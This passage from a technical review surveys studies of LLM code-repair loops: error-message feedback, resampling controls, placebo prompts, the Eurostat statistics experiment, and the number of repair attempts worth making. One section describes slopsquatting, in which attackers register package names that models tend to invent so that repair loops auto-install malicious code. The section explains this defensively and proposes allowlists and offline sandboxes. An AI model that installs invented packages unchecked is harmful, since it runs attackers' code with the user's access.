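Sun and colleagues measured the outcome in two ways. The first, repair success, requires a program to finish normally within 180 seconds and produce acceptable output. Output without error messages passes automatically. Otherwise, a language model reads the output and rejects the program if it finds signs of trouble, such as a failed curve fit. This test is stricter than checking that the program ran, but it can't detect a wrong result when the output shows no sign of a problem.

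The second measure, the reference pass, uses a language model to compare the final program with a hidden solution known to be correct. The model awards up to 50 points for correct behaviour, 30 for completeness, 10 for suitable use of ROOT and 10 for robustness. A program passes if it runs and scores at least 80. It does not lose points for using a different method from the hidden solution.

| Measure | Direct error feedback | Error-RAG |
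|---|---|---|
| Repair success | 67 of 113 (59.3%) | 88 of 113 (77.9%) |
| Reference pass | 44 of 85 (51.8%) | 56 of 85 (65.9%) |

The second row covers only the 85 tasks for which both methods received a reference score, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those in the first row. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between methods is about 10 to 27 percentage points for repair success and about 4 to 25 for the reference pass, so chance would not easily explain either difference.

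Error-RAG repaired 26 programs that direct feedback did not, while direct feedback repaired five that Error-RAG did not. Error-RAG's lead also grew with each further attempt. After one repair, its success rate was 46.0%, compared with 38.1% for direct feedback, a gap of about 8 points. After five repairs, the gap was nearly 19 points. Further attempts also helped under direct feedback, but they didn't make up for the missing information.

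This comparison is the strongest evidence here that the content of a repair prompt matters, because both methods began with the same failures. It doesn't show which part of Error-RAG made the difference, since direct feedback lacked both the lookup and the planner. The planner also writes a short diagnosis and a repair instruction, so the diagnosis alone may account for some of the gain.

The reference pass is also a less exact test than comparing the result with a known number. A program can lose 20 of the 50 points for correct behaviour and still pass if it earns full marks elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash assigned the scores, and the same model also planned the repairs and judged the output.

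A planner can also choose the wrong action. In one of the 275 tasks, the system with lookups stopped because it attributed the failure to the environment, but a version without lookups solved the task. The system stopped for this reason on five tasks in that part of the study. Counting all five as successes would raise its final success rate only from 90.9% to 92.7%.

The same kind of information also helps when it is supplied with the original request. In Sun and colleagues' tests, adding relevant ROOT code and worked examples raised the share of programs that ran at the first attempt from 51.3% to 64.0%. The 113 programs in the repair comparison had failed despite this help, so the gain from Error-RAG was additional. The complete system used about twice as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, but its cost per successful task rose by only 3.2%, partly because it needed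 fewer repairs.

The gain may not be as large in Python. ROOT is a specialised framework, and a model may be less accurate about its classes than about those of pandas. In a pandas script, the missing information is often about the data, such as a column's type or an unexpected value. Inspecting the table would then serve the same purpose as looking up ROOT's code. CatDB's catalogue provides this kind of information, and in CRANE-LLM, the notebook study in the previous section, a summary of the data in memory helped GPT-5 explain more crashes.

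### When a repair changes the type of error

A program can contain several faults, so fixing one may reveal an error of a different type. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) observed this in a related task, translating short programs between programming languages. Their system has two repair prompts. If a translation crashes or doesn't compile, the model receives the error message. If it runs but fails a test, the model receives the test input, the expected output and the actual output.

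After one round of repair, the share of correct translations rose from 56.3% to 70.3% for Codestral, a model trained for programming, and from 8.5% to 11.7% for Mistral, a smaller general model. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not compare their two prompts with one prompt for all errors, so we can't tell from these gains whether having two helps. The models tested were all small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, and current models would probably do better.

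In a set of 56 translations, one round of repair reduced the number of Codestral's programs that crashed or didn't compile from 19 to 10, but the number that ran and gave a wrong output rose from 6 to 10. The wrong logic may have been there from the start, hidden by an error that stopped the program earlier. Kowalczuk and colleagues saw this in Go programs, some of which still had logical errors after Codestral removed the unused imports that the compiler had rejected.

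A loop that matches its prompts to errors therefore has to classify the result of every run, as CatDB does. In this benchmark, wrong outputs got their own prompt because each task came with tests, which a new data analysis usually lacks. A loop that checks only for crashes would have accepted all ten wrong programs.

### Missing packages and invented names

CatDB's stored fix for a missing package creates a security risk. When a script imports a package that isn't installed, CatDB installs it and reruns the script. CoLLM's repair prompt also suggests installing missing packages after an ImportError. The usual command, `pip install`, downloads the package from PyPI, a public website where anyone can register an unused name.

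This fix is meant for real packages that aren't installed, but language models sometimes invent package names. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the loop wastes an attempt. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish a malicious package under one of them. The repair loop then installs it, the import succeeds, and the attacker's code runs with the same access as the script. Python raises the same exception for an invented package as for a real one that isn't installed, so a system that sorts errors by exception can't distinguish the two cases.

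*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack slopsquatting. It is a variation on typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular package names and wait for people to mistype a name.

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2024 invented packages in 576,000 code samples. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that, in their study, an average of 5.2% of package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% from open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

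*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* also reports that five leading models from 2026 invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the best commercial models two years earlier. All five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 of them for Python. Shared names are especially useful to an attacker, who could reach users of all five models by registering just one.

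Models that people run on their own computers seem to do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), an automatic check of 823 package names from such models flagged 179, or 21.7%. Only half of the flagged names, including `sklearn-ai` and `pyyamlplus`, were missing from PyPI, or about 11% of all 823 names. The other flagged packages existed but had suspicious descriptions.

One of the suspicious names was `skimage`, which Python scripts use to import an image library that PyPI lists as `scikit-image`. If the library is missing, the error message contains `skimage`, and a repair that copies this name into the installation command requests a different package. The mismatch also complicates measurement. The first three versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* counted import names of real packages as package names, an error the current version corrects.

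These rates probably understate the risk during repair, because a repair loop installs a package only after an import fails. On a computer that already has pandas, scikit-learn and other common libraries, most real packages import successfully, so invented names make up a larger share of failed imports than of all the package names that models generate.

Checking that a package name exists on PyPI is not enough protection, because the attacker registers the name there. A safer system installs only packages from an approved list. CatDB had no such list in 2025, but Fathollahzadeh and colleagues suggest adding one. A sandbox without internet access, like the one in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, prevents the download. The repair prompt for a failed import could then list the available packages and ask the model to rewrite the step with one of them.

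## Does the error message help, or only the extra attempt?

When a repair loop sends an error back to the model, the model gets both information about the failure and another attempt. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a second program written from the same prompt may work where the first one failed. If a study compares a repair loop with a single attempt, any improvement could come from the message, the extra attempt or both.

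Resampling can separate the effect of the error message from the effect of the extra attempt. The system sends the original question again, without the failed program or the error, as many times as the repair loop would have tried. If the repair loop does no better than resampling, the message added nothing. The Error-RAG comparison in the previous section lacked this control. Both of its methods sent a message, so the comparison shows that one message was better than the other, but not that either was better than starting again.

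### What extra attempts achieve on their own

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect check accepts correct programs and no others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^k
```

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.4, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. In a study comparing one attempt with a loop of three, the success rate would therefore nearly double even if every error message were blank.

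In practice, p differs between tasks, and extra attempts help only with tasks that the model solves some of the time. A model that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the others also has an average p of 40%, but extra attempts would not help it.

Most loops for data analysis also lack a perfect check. Suppose 80% of programs run and half of those are correct, which again makes p = 0.4. A loop that accepts the first program that runs will almost always have one after three attempts, but only half of the accepted programs will be correct. The success rate is therefore about 50%, compared with 78% with a perfect check.

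### Self-Debug and the comparison at equal cost

Early results suggested that feedback helped. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presented Self-Debug, a repair loop in which a model revises its program for up to ten rounds. Accuracy rose by as much as 12 percentage points on tasks with unit tests.

One experiment partly separates the effect of the error message from the effect of the extra attempt. In one version, the model received only a sentence saying that its program was wrong, while in another it also received the results of the failed tests. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

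| Task | No repair | Notice that the program is wrong | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Translating C++ into Python (TransCoder) | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 |

The bare notice produced 6.0 of the 7.8 points gained on the Python problems but only 3.6 of the 11.5 points gained on the translations, so the test results mattered more for the translations. The notice made almost no difference (73.2% to 73.4%) on Spider, a benchmark of database questions without unit tests, because GPT-4 had to determine whether its own query was wrong.

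This experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done by starting over. Chen and colleagues reported that repair could match baselines that generated more than ten times as many programs. But in their most detailed example, the Spider questions, the baseline had no tests and chose among its programs by majority vote.

Two months later, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with resampling, using equal amounts of compute, in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama programming problems with unit tests. After each failure, the model wrote a short explanation of the error and a repaired program.

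The study compared repair with independent sampling at equal numbers of programs, counting each repaired version as a program. Ten initial programs repaired once each make up to 20 programs, so the study compared them with 20 independent ones. On APPS, a collection of harder problems, a varied set of first drafts helped GPT-4 more than many repairs of the same draft. With ten initial programs and one repair of each, its success rate was 1.05 times the rate with 20 independent programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, which make up to 22 programs, its success rate was only 0.97 times the rate with 22 independent ones.

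Counting programs leaves out the tokens used to write the explanations, so Olausson and colleagues also compared the methods by the number of tokens generated. The overall trends were the same. Repair often brought a modest gain and sometimes none.

"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" tested whether models' poor explanations of their errors were limiting repair. When a stronger model wrote the explanations for a weaker one, repair beat generating new programs from scratch at every sampling budget tested. In the same study, 16 programmers explained the errors in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations and 33.3% with its own. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and seven of the programmers' were clearly inaccurate. A good diagnosis can therefore help a great deal, but in an ordinary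 repair loop the model has only the error message and its own interpretation of it.

### Placebo messages

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared error messages with a placebo, as drug trials do with medicines. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, attempted short Python problems. After a failure, the model got up to eight retries. The placebo was the failed program with a notice that it was incorrect. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

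| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Original question only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |

The test output seems to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points when compared with no retry, but lowers it by 6.1 points when compared with resampling. The test output included the failing input, the expected value and the actual value, but was never significantly better than the placebo.

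Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency of a model to stay close to a program it has just seen. With the failed program in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Anchoring did less harm as the models improved, and for the largest of the three, the difference from resampling was small enough to be due to chance.

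İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found a similar pattern on harder cases. The experiment used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Resampling solved 26 of them. Showing the model its failed program solved 18 fewer, but adding facts from the failed tests brought the number back up to 26. A placebo of the same shape did worse, so the facts were useful, but they only offset the harm of showing the failed code.

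Larger models seem to benefit more from error messages. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave models five attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, either with error messages (repair) or independently (resampling). Resampling did better with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%), while repair did better with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% both ways. The gaps amount to six problems or fewer. The two methods also used different temperatures, so the messages may not be the only cause of the gaps.

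Even with larger models, much of the benefit may come from telling the model that its program failed. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication study, found that test results produced the highest repair rate overall, 66.6% after a single attempt. But a simple notice of failure was competitive, and did slightly better on HumanEval.

### The Eurostat experiment

All of these tests used programming problems. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, studied the same question in data analysis, using 30 tasks based on seven datasets from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote Python programs that requested the data from Eurostat's online service and computed answers such as the gap between female and male unemployment rates.

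Necula ran every task three times under each of four conditions, which makes 90 runs per condition and 360 in total:

- **Question only:** the model received the task, the name of the dataset and the required output format, and had one attempt.
- **Metadata:** it also received a card listing the dataset's dimensions, codes and units, and still had one attempt.
- **Retries with messages:** it started with the same prompt as in the metadata condition and had up to three attempts. After a failure, it received a short error message.
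- **Retries without messages:** it again had up to three attempts, but after a failure the system resent the original prompt unchanged.

The acceptance check tested only whether the program was allowed to run, finished without a crash and returned output in the required format. The model received no information about whether its answer was correct. Necula scored the answers separately against saved copies of the data. To count as exactly correct, an answer had to come from a program that ran and have the right dataset, filters, shape, values and unit.

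| Condition | Programs that ran | Exactly correct | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Metadata | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Retries with messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Retries without messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The metadata raised exact correctness by 23.3 points. It mainly improved the model's choice of filters, such as the codes for an age group or a type of price. Wrong filters caused 39 runs to fail when the model had only the question, compared with four when it also had the metadata.

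Retrying with the error message and retrying without it each produced 69 correct answers out of 90. Each version was correct in 12 runs where the other was not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −12.2 to 13.3 percentage points.

The error messages may have helped a few more programs run. Three runs failed without them, but one of those failures was a server error at Anthropic, unrelated to the code. Even with retries, at least one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. Retries with or without error messages could not correct these answers, because they had passed the acceptance check.

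The types of failure help explain why the messages added so little. In the metadata condition, 15 of the 21 failures to run occurred because the program imported `sys`, a standard Python module that the safety check did not allow. Most programs did not import this module, so a new program would usually avoid the problem even without any information about the rule.

### What the output specification changed

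Necula first ran the experiment with an incomplete description of the output. The description didn't specify how to label the entries in a ranking or whether to write units as codes or in words. A program might label Romania with the key `geo`, as Eurostat does, but the scoring program accepted only the key `code`. The scoring program also required units in words, so it rejected `CP_MEUR`, Eurostat's code for million euro at current prices.

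With this description, retries with error messages produced only 53.3% correct answers. That rose to 76.7% after Necula specified the labels and units. Most of the gap came from mismatched labels rather than wrong statistics, since rescoring the original answers to accept any label for ranking entries raised the figure to 74.4%.

The incomplete description also made the repair loop look less useful. With that description, retries with error messages beat a single attempt with metadata by only 8.9 points, which could have been chance, compared with 25.6 points with the complete description. The messages couldn't have corrected the labels, because the acceptance check didn't test for them. A user whose program feeds its output into another program could have the same problem, and one more sentence in the first prompt would prevent it.

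### How far the Eurostat result reaches

The equal scores don't prove that error messages are useless, because the confidence interval runs from a loss of 12 points to a benefit of 13. Most runs also succeeded at the first attempt, so few runs involved an error message. Only 20 runs in the condition with messages needed a retry, and 14 of these ended with a correct answer, compared with 10 of 15 in the condition without messages.

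Retries explain only part of the two retry conditions' lead over the metadata condition, which allowed a single attempt. Each retry condition had 23 more correct answers, but at most 14 of its correct answers came after a retry. The rest of the lead arose at the first attempt, when all three conditions used the same prompt, so it was probably due to chance.

The error messages were deliberately limited to forbidden code, crashes and badly formatted output. They did not report, for instance, that a filter had returned no rows. Messages with more detail about the data might have worked better. The experiment also used one model and only 30 tasks, all of which named the right dataset. A model that had to find the dataset itself might have made more errors that a message can explain.

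### Richer messages

Some studies have found large gains from more informative error messages. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had models plan a series of commands in 50 simple text games, with at most four attempts per game. In one game, a plan failed because it included the command "open chest" when the chest was already open. The basic error message reported only that the command was not allowed at that point.

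A Qwen2.5-Coder model with 14 billion parameters won 28% of the games when it received basic error messages. A message that named the rejected command and its position in the plan raised this to 36%. When the message also listed commands allowed at that point, the model won 72%. A smaller Llama model improved from 16% to 58%. In a test on 15 of the games, raising the limit from four attempts to eight didn't help either model when it received only the basic message.

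In a pandas script, the equivalent would be a KeyError followed by a list of the table's columns. But games have a short list of valid commands, and few mistakes in data analysis come with a similar list of alternatives. Ray and Goyal also compared messages only with each other, so their main experiment doesn't show how well resampling would have done.

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, did include resampling. They studied programs that run but fail a test, and used information theory to explain why these are hard to repair. Let L be the faulty line, b the verdict that the test failed, y the program's output and τ an execution trace, which records the values of the variables at each step. For a given test, the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict, so:

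```
I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)
```

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which a message reduces the uncertainty about L. A verdict carries at most one bit, while identifying one of 32 equally likely lines takes five. The output can carry more than the verdict, and the trace more than the output. The inequality limits how much information a message can contribute, but a model may not be able to use all of it.

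Adnan and Kuhn tested this on tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve with an ordinary repair loop of six attempts. The models then got six more attempts, either as fresh samples or in a new repair loop that responded to each failed test by returning the program with the variables' values written beside the lines. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many Python libraries, resampling solved 227 of 1,014 cases (22.4%) and the new loop solved 299 (29.5%). The abstract gives the second figure as 26.7%, but the counts for the four models add up to 299.

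The advantage of traces over resampling was larger for bigger models. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 58 of 214 cases with traces and 34 with resampling. A capable model that fails a task repeatedly may write much the same wrong program each time, so fresh samples add little. But showing the traces of all failed tests at once solved 261 cases, fewer than showing only the first.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, traces gave no advantage over resampling. Resampling solved 29 of 449 cases and traces solved 22, a difference that could be chance. Some tests were hidden, so the loop could not produce a trace for them, but traces didn't help on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that these programs often used the wrong method. A trace accurately shows each step of such a program, but the model needs a different approach.

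### Does the message have to match the error?

A message can also help for reasons unrelated to the particular failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) studied programs that control a simulated robot arm. After a failure, the system looked up a short instruction for that type of error, such as a reminder to lift an object after grasping it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. Within five retries, the system recovered from 85.3% of 252 initial failures, compared with 68.3% under resampling.

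However, instructions for a different type of error and a single fixed instruction for each task both worked just as well (86.1% each). The instructions seem to have helped because they contained good general advice about the task. This is a reason to doubt that targeted repair prompts work because errors are sorted by type.

General advice can be given before the first attempt. When Aphale and Singh used the fixed prompt from the start, the success rate of the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After up to six attempts, this approach succeeded about as often as the system that chose its instructions after each failure, and it used fewer tokens. But advice can be wrong for a task. When the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, an instruction to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

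### A gain counted in programs that ran

Studies of data analysis often compare a repair loop with a single attempt and count how many programs run. Jansen, Manukyan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for data analysis automation*, made this comparison with mergen, a tool that writes and runs R code. They ran GPT-3.5 ten times on each of 20 bioinformatics tasks, which they rated from 1 to 5 for complexity. The repair loop raised the share of programs that ran by 15 to 52.5 percentage points for tasks of complexity 2 to 5.

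The loop allowed up to three corrections, but its prompts also included the first two lines of each data file. At complexity 2, adding these lines without any repair raised the share of programs that ran by 20 percentage points, nearly all of the 22.5-point gain from the full loop. At complexity 3, the lines alone accounted for 15 of the 52.5 points gained, so the retries mattered more. Because no condition generated new programs without showing the error message, the effect of the messages cannot be separated from that of the extra attempts.

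Many of the programs that ran gave wrong answers. Jansen and colleagues compared the loop's results with the expected answers by hand. The share of correct programs was 60% at complexity 1, 88% at complexity 2, 25% at complexity 3 and 13% at complexity 4. At complexity 5 it was zero, even though the loop had raised the share of programs that ran by 15 points. They didn't check the answers from single attempts this way, so the study doesn't show whether the loop made correct answers more common.

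### When a message adds something that a fresh sample lacks

Resampling can fix mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. If one version of the rainfall script misspells a column name, the next will probably spell it correctly. But if the model makes the same mistake in every version, p is close to zero for that task, and so is 1 − (1 − p)^k for any realistic number of attempts.

Such repeated mistakes often come from a fact missing from the prompt. If the prompt for the home-sales file doesn't mention that some prices contain commas, each new script is likely to crash on them. The error message shows a value that caused the crash, such as "1,204", which the model could not have found in the prompt.

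A useful message therefore contains facts about the data or the computer that were not in the original prompt, such as the columns left after a join, the value that pandas could not convert, or the version of a library. *DS-STAR* (2025) describes a data science agent that follows this approach. When a solution script crashes, the agent's repair prompt contains a shortened traceback and descriptions of the data files.

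A system that can gather such facts before the first attempt should put them in the first prompt, as Necula did with the metadata. This can also prevent silent errors, which never trigger a repair message. The error message after a crash is most useful for facts that emerge only when the code runs.

A repair prompt can leave out the failed program even when the error message is useful. Experiments by Verma and İşcan suggest that including the program can reduce the performance of small models. Aphale and Singh's robot system recovered from only 21.4% of failures when the model edited the old program, though the instructions also changed in that version, so the old program may not be the only cause. The evidence for including the failed program is more favourable with larger models, since adding traces to the failed code worked better than resampling on BigCodeBench.

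A repair loop could use the errors to decide whether to generate another program or inspect the data first. If two programs generated from scratch crash for different reasons, another sample is a reasonable next step. If both crash on the same column with the same exception, the model probably lacks information about that column, and the loop should inspect the data before trying again.

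## How many repair attempts are worth making?

Published systems differ widely in how many repair attempts they allow, and developers rarely test these limits. Necula's Eurostat loop allowed three attempts and CatDB up to 15 corrections. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) reports that MapCoder, a system for competitive programming problems, allowed 25.

On programming problems with tests, most of the benefit comes from the first two to four repair attempts. Repair loops for data analysis often stop sooner because they accept the first program that runs.

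### Ten repairs with five tools

Kiecker and colleagues ran four published tools and a simple baseline with up to ten repairs per task. INTERVENOR and OpenCodeInterpreter write programs from a description, CASCADE writes tests, and LDB translates programs between languages. The baseline also writes tests, and it imitates a person who pastes each error back into a chat. Each tool ran with three low-cost models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

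The table shows the percentage by which each repair increased the number of completed tasks, averaged over the three models. The last column gives the largest gain from any single repair after the fifth.

| Tool | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Best of repairs 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat baseline | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
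| CASCADE | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| LDB | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

These gains are relative, so they can be very large for a tool that completes few tasks at first. If a tool completes 10 of 100 tasks at first and 97 after one repair, the gain is 870%.

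Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three to four repairs bring most of the achievable gain. Compounding the averages in the table gives a rough check. Three repairs produced about two-thirds of the total gain for INTERVENOR, 77% for the baseline, and more than 90% for the other tools. After four repairs, every tool had at least 80% of its total gain.

The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. With LDB, Qwen3.5 began near 30% and Gemma 4 near 85%, but both levelled off after about the same number of repairs. The tool matters because it can change when the model sees the tests. One version of OpenCodeInterpreter included them in the first prompt, while the other revealed them only through error messages. The second version's large first gain therefore came mostly from information that the first version already had.

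The study ran most configurations only once, and all three models were low-cost. Other studies that tested a wider range of models found larger differences between models.

### Five attempts with seven models

Arimbur gave seven models up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem and each of 257 MBPP problems. After each failure, the model received the problem, its last program and the error message. The table shows the cumulative percentage of MBPP problems solved after each attempt.

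| Model | First attempt | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 3 repairs | 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 65.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.8 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
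| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 30 percentage points over four repairs, 28 of them from the first two. It solved 164 problems at the first attempt, and the successive repairs solved another 59, 13, 4 and 1.

The gains shrink partly because fewer unsolved problems remain, and partly because those that remain are the hardest for the model. The first repair solved 59 of the 93 remaining problems, or 63%. The second solved 38% of those still left, the third 19% and the fourth 6%. If every problem had the same chance of being solved at each attempt, these percentages would stay about the same.

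Across all models and both benchmarks, the first two repair attempts produced between 76% and 95% of the total gain. Models differed more in the share of failures they could repair. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually solved 16 of the 22 problems it had failed at first, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 16 of 54.

Some of these repairs had little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed its reasoning into its answers, which sometimes prevented the test system from extracting the code. A second attempt could fix this without changing the code's logic, so some of the gains came from how the test was set up.

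### Which errors do repairs fix?

The chance of a successful repair depends on the error. In Arimbur's HumanEval results, models repaired about 77% of NameErrors and 66% of SyntaxErrors but only 45% of AssertionErrors. An AssertionError here means the program ran but failed a test because it returned a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name identifies the name, while a failed test may reveal little about which step is wrong. On MBPP, whose problems are shorter, models repaired about 63% of AssertionErrors.

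Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar pattern on programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. In Python, the next attempt improved on 24 of 29 programs that had crashed, but on only 192 of 572 that had given a wrong answer and 22 of 118 that had run too slowly. These rates are not directly comparable with Arimbur's because Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more test cases than the last, even if it still failed some.

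They also found that more attempts can help on hard problems. They selected the 32 problems that four models had failed most often and allowed up to ten attempts at each. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over many attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini levelled off after one or two. In a pilot test with DeepSeek-R1, success stopped rising only after the eighth attempt.

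Kiecker and colleagues, by contrast, found that the model hardly affects the shape of the curve. Their three models may have been too similar to reveal the difference, or their tasks too easy. However, Zhang and Kothari chose problems that the models had just failed, so even fresh attempts without feedback would probably have solved some of them. Their feedback was also unusually informative, since it included the failing input and the expected output.

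### Asking the model to reason before it repairs

A better repair prompt can reduce the number of attempts needed. Arimbur compared three prompts on HumanEval, with two repair attempts each. The minimal prompt contained the error message and a request for corrected code. The second asked the model to explain the bug in one or two sentences before fixing it. The chain-of-thought prompt asked the model what the error revealed, what caused it and how to fix it. The table shows the percentage points gained through repair.

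| Model | Minimal | Explain, then fix | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not available | 9.1 | 10.4 |

Chain of thought did best with every model, but it is uncertain by how much. The share of problems Llama 3.3 70B solved at the first attempt varied from 81.1% to 84.1%, although the repair prompt could not have affected that attempt. The same model gained 8.0 points from two repairs with the minimal prompt in Arimbur's main experiment, but 6.7 here. Differences between runs may therefore explain part of the 5.5-point advantage.

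### Attempt curves for charts and statistics

Attempt curves also exist for drawing charts, a common data-science task. *VisCoder* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used 175 tasks in which a model receives an instruction and a preview of a pandas table, then writes code for one of three Python charting libraries (Matplotlib, Seaborn or Plotly). The repair loop allowed up to three repairs and accepted any program that ran without an error and produced a chart.

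GPT-4o then scored the charts from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the instruction. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of tasks with a score of at least 75, before and after the repairs. The other columns show the percentage of programs that ran.

| Model and library | First attempt | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 3 repairs | Good chart before | Good chart after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
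| GPT-4o, Matplotlib | 94.9 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 93 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, Seaborn | 83.4 | 90.3 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 80 | 86 |
| GPT-4o, Plotly | 77.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 97.7 | 70 | 83 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Matplotlib | 88.6 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Seaborn | 62.3 | 69.1 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 57 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Plotly | 69.1 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 51 | 67 |

As with programming problems, the first repair brings the largest gain. In *VisCoder2* (2025), a follow-up study of chart code in several programming languages, GPT-4.1 was still improving at the third repair. The share of its Python programs that ran rose from 64.3% before any repair to 75.0% after one, 81.6% after two and 84.2% after three.

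But the number of good charts rose more slowly than the number of programs that ran. With Plotly, repairs got another 50 of GPT-4o-mini's 175 programs to run but added only about 28 good charts. The repaired programs were for tasks that were harder for the model, which may explain part of the difference. A curve that counts only running programs therefore overstates the value of each repair.

The error counts also show that an exception's name doesn't reliably predict how easy it is to repair. NameErrors were the easiest to repair on HumanEval, but with Seaborn, GPT-4o-mini had 43 NameErrors at first and 47 after three repair attempts. Ni and colleagues also found that their own model, VisCoder-7B, removed most AttributeErrors but few ValueErrors. It didn't look at the table again between attempts, so it repeated the same wrong assumptions about the data.

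In Necula's Eurostat experiment, the gains from repair ended even sooner. Runs in which the model received error messages took 1.233 attempts on average, which implies that of the 20 runs that needed a repair, only one needed a second. Allowing more attempts would have changed nothing, because every program already ran.

### What changes when there are no tests

The curves for programming problems shouldn't be applied directly to data analysis, mainly because data analysis loops usually lack tests. In the experiments by Arimbur and by Zhang and Kothari, the loop ran tests after every attempt and continued if the answer was wrong. Most first failures on HumanEval were AssertionErrors, so a loop without tests would have accepted those programs at the first attempt and never repaired them.

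*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from making code valid separately from the gain from tests. The tool repairs Java programs in stages, with up to five retries. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and scored its programs with tests that the repair loop did not use. Fixing compilation errors, which prevent a Java program from running, raised the share of correct programs from 71.7% to 76.4%. Repairs based on a few example tests raised it to 79.5%, and the remaining stages added just over one percentage point.

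An analysis loop can expect at most the first kind of gain, unless the analyst adds some checks.

### Revising a whole project

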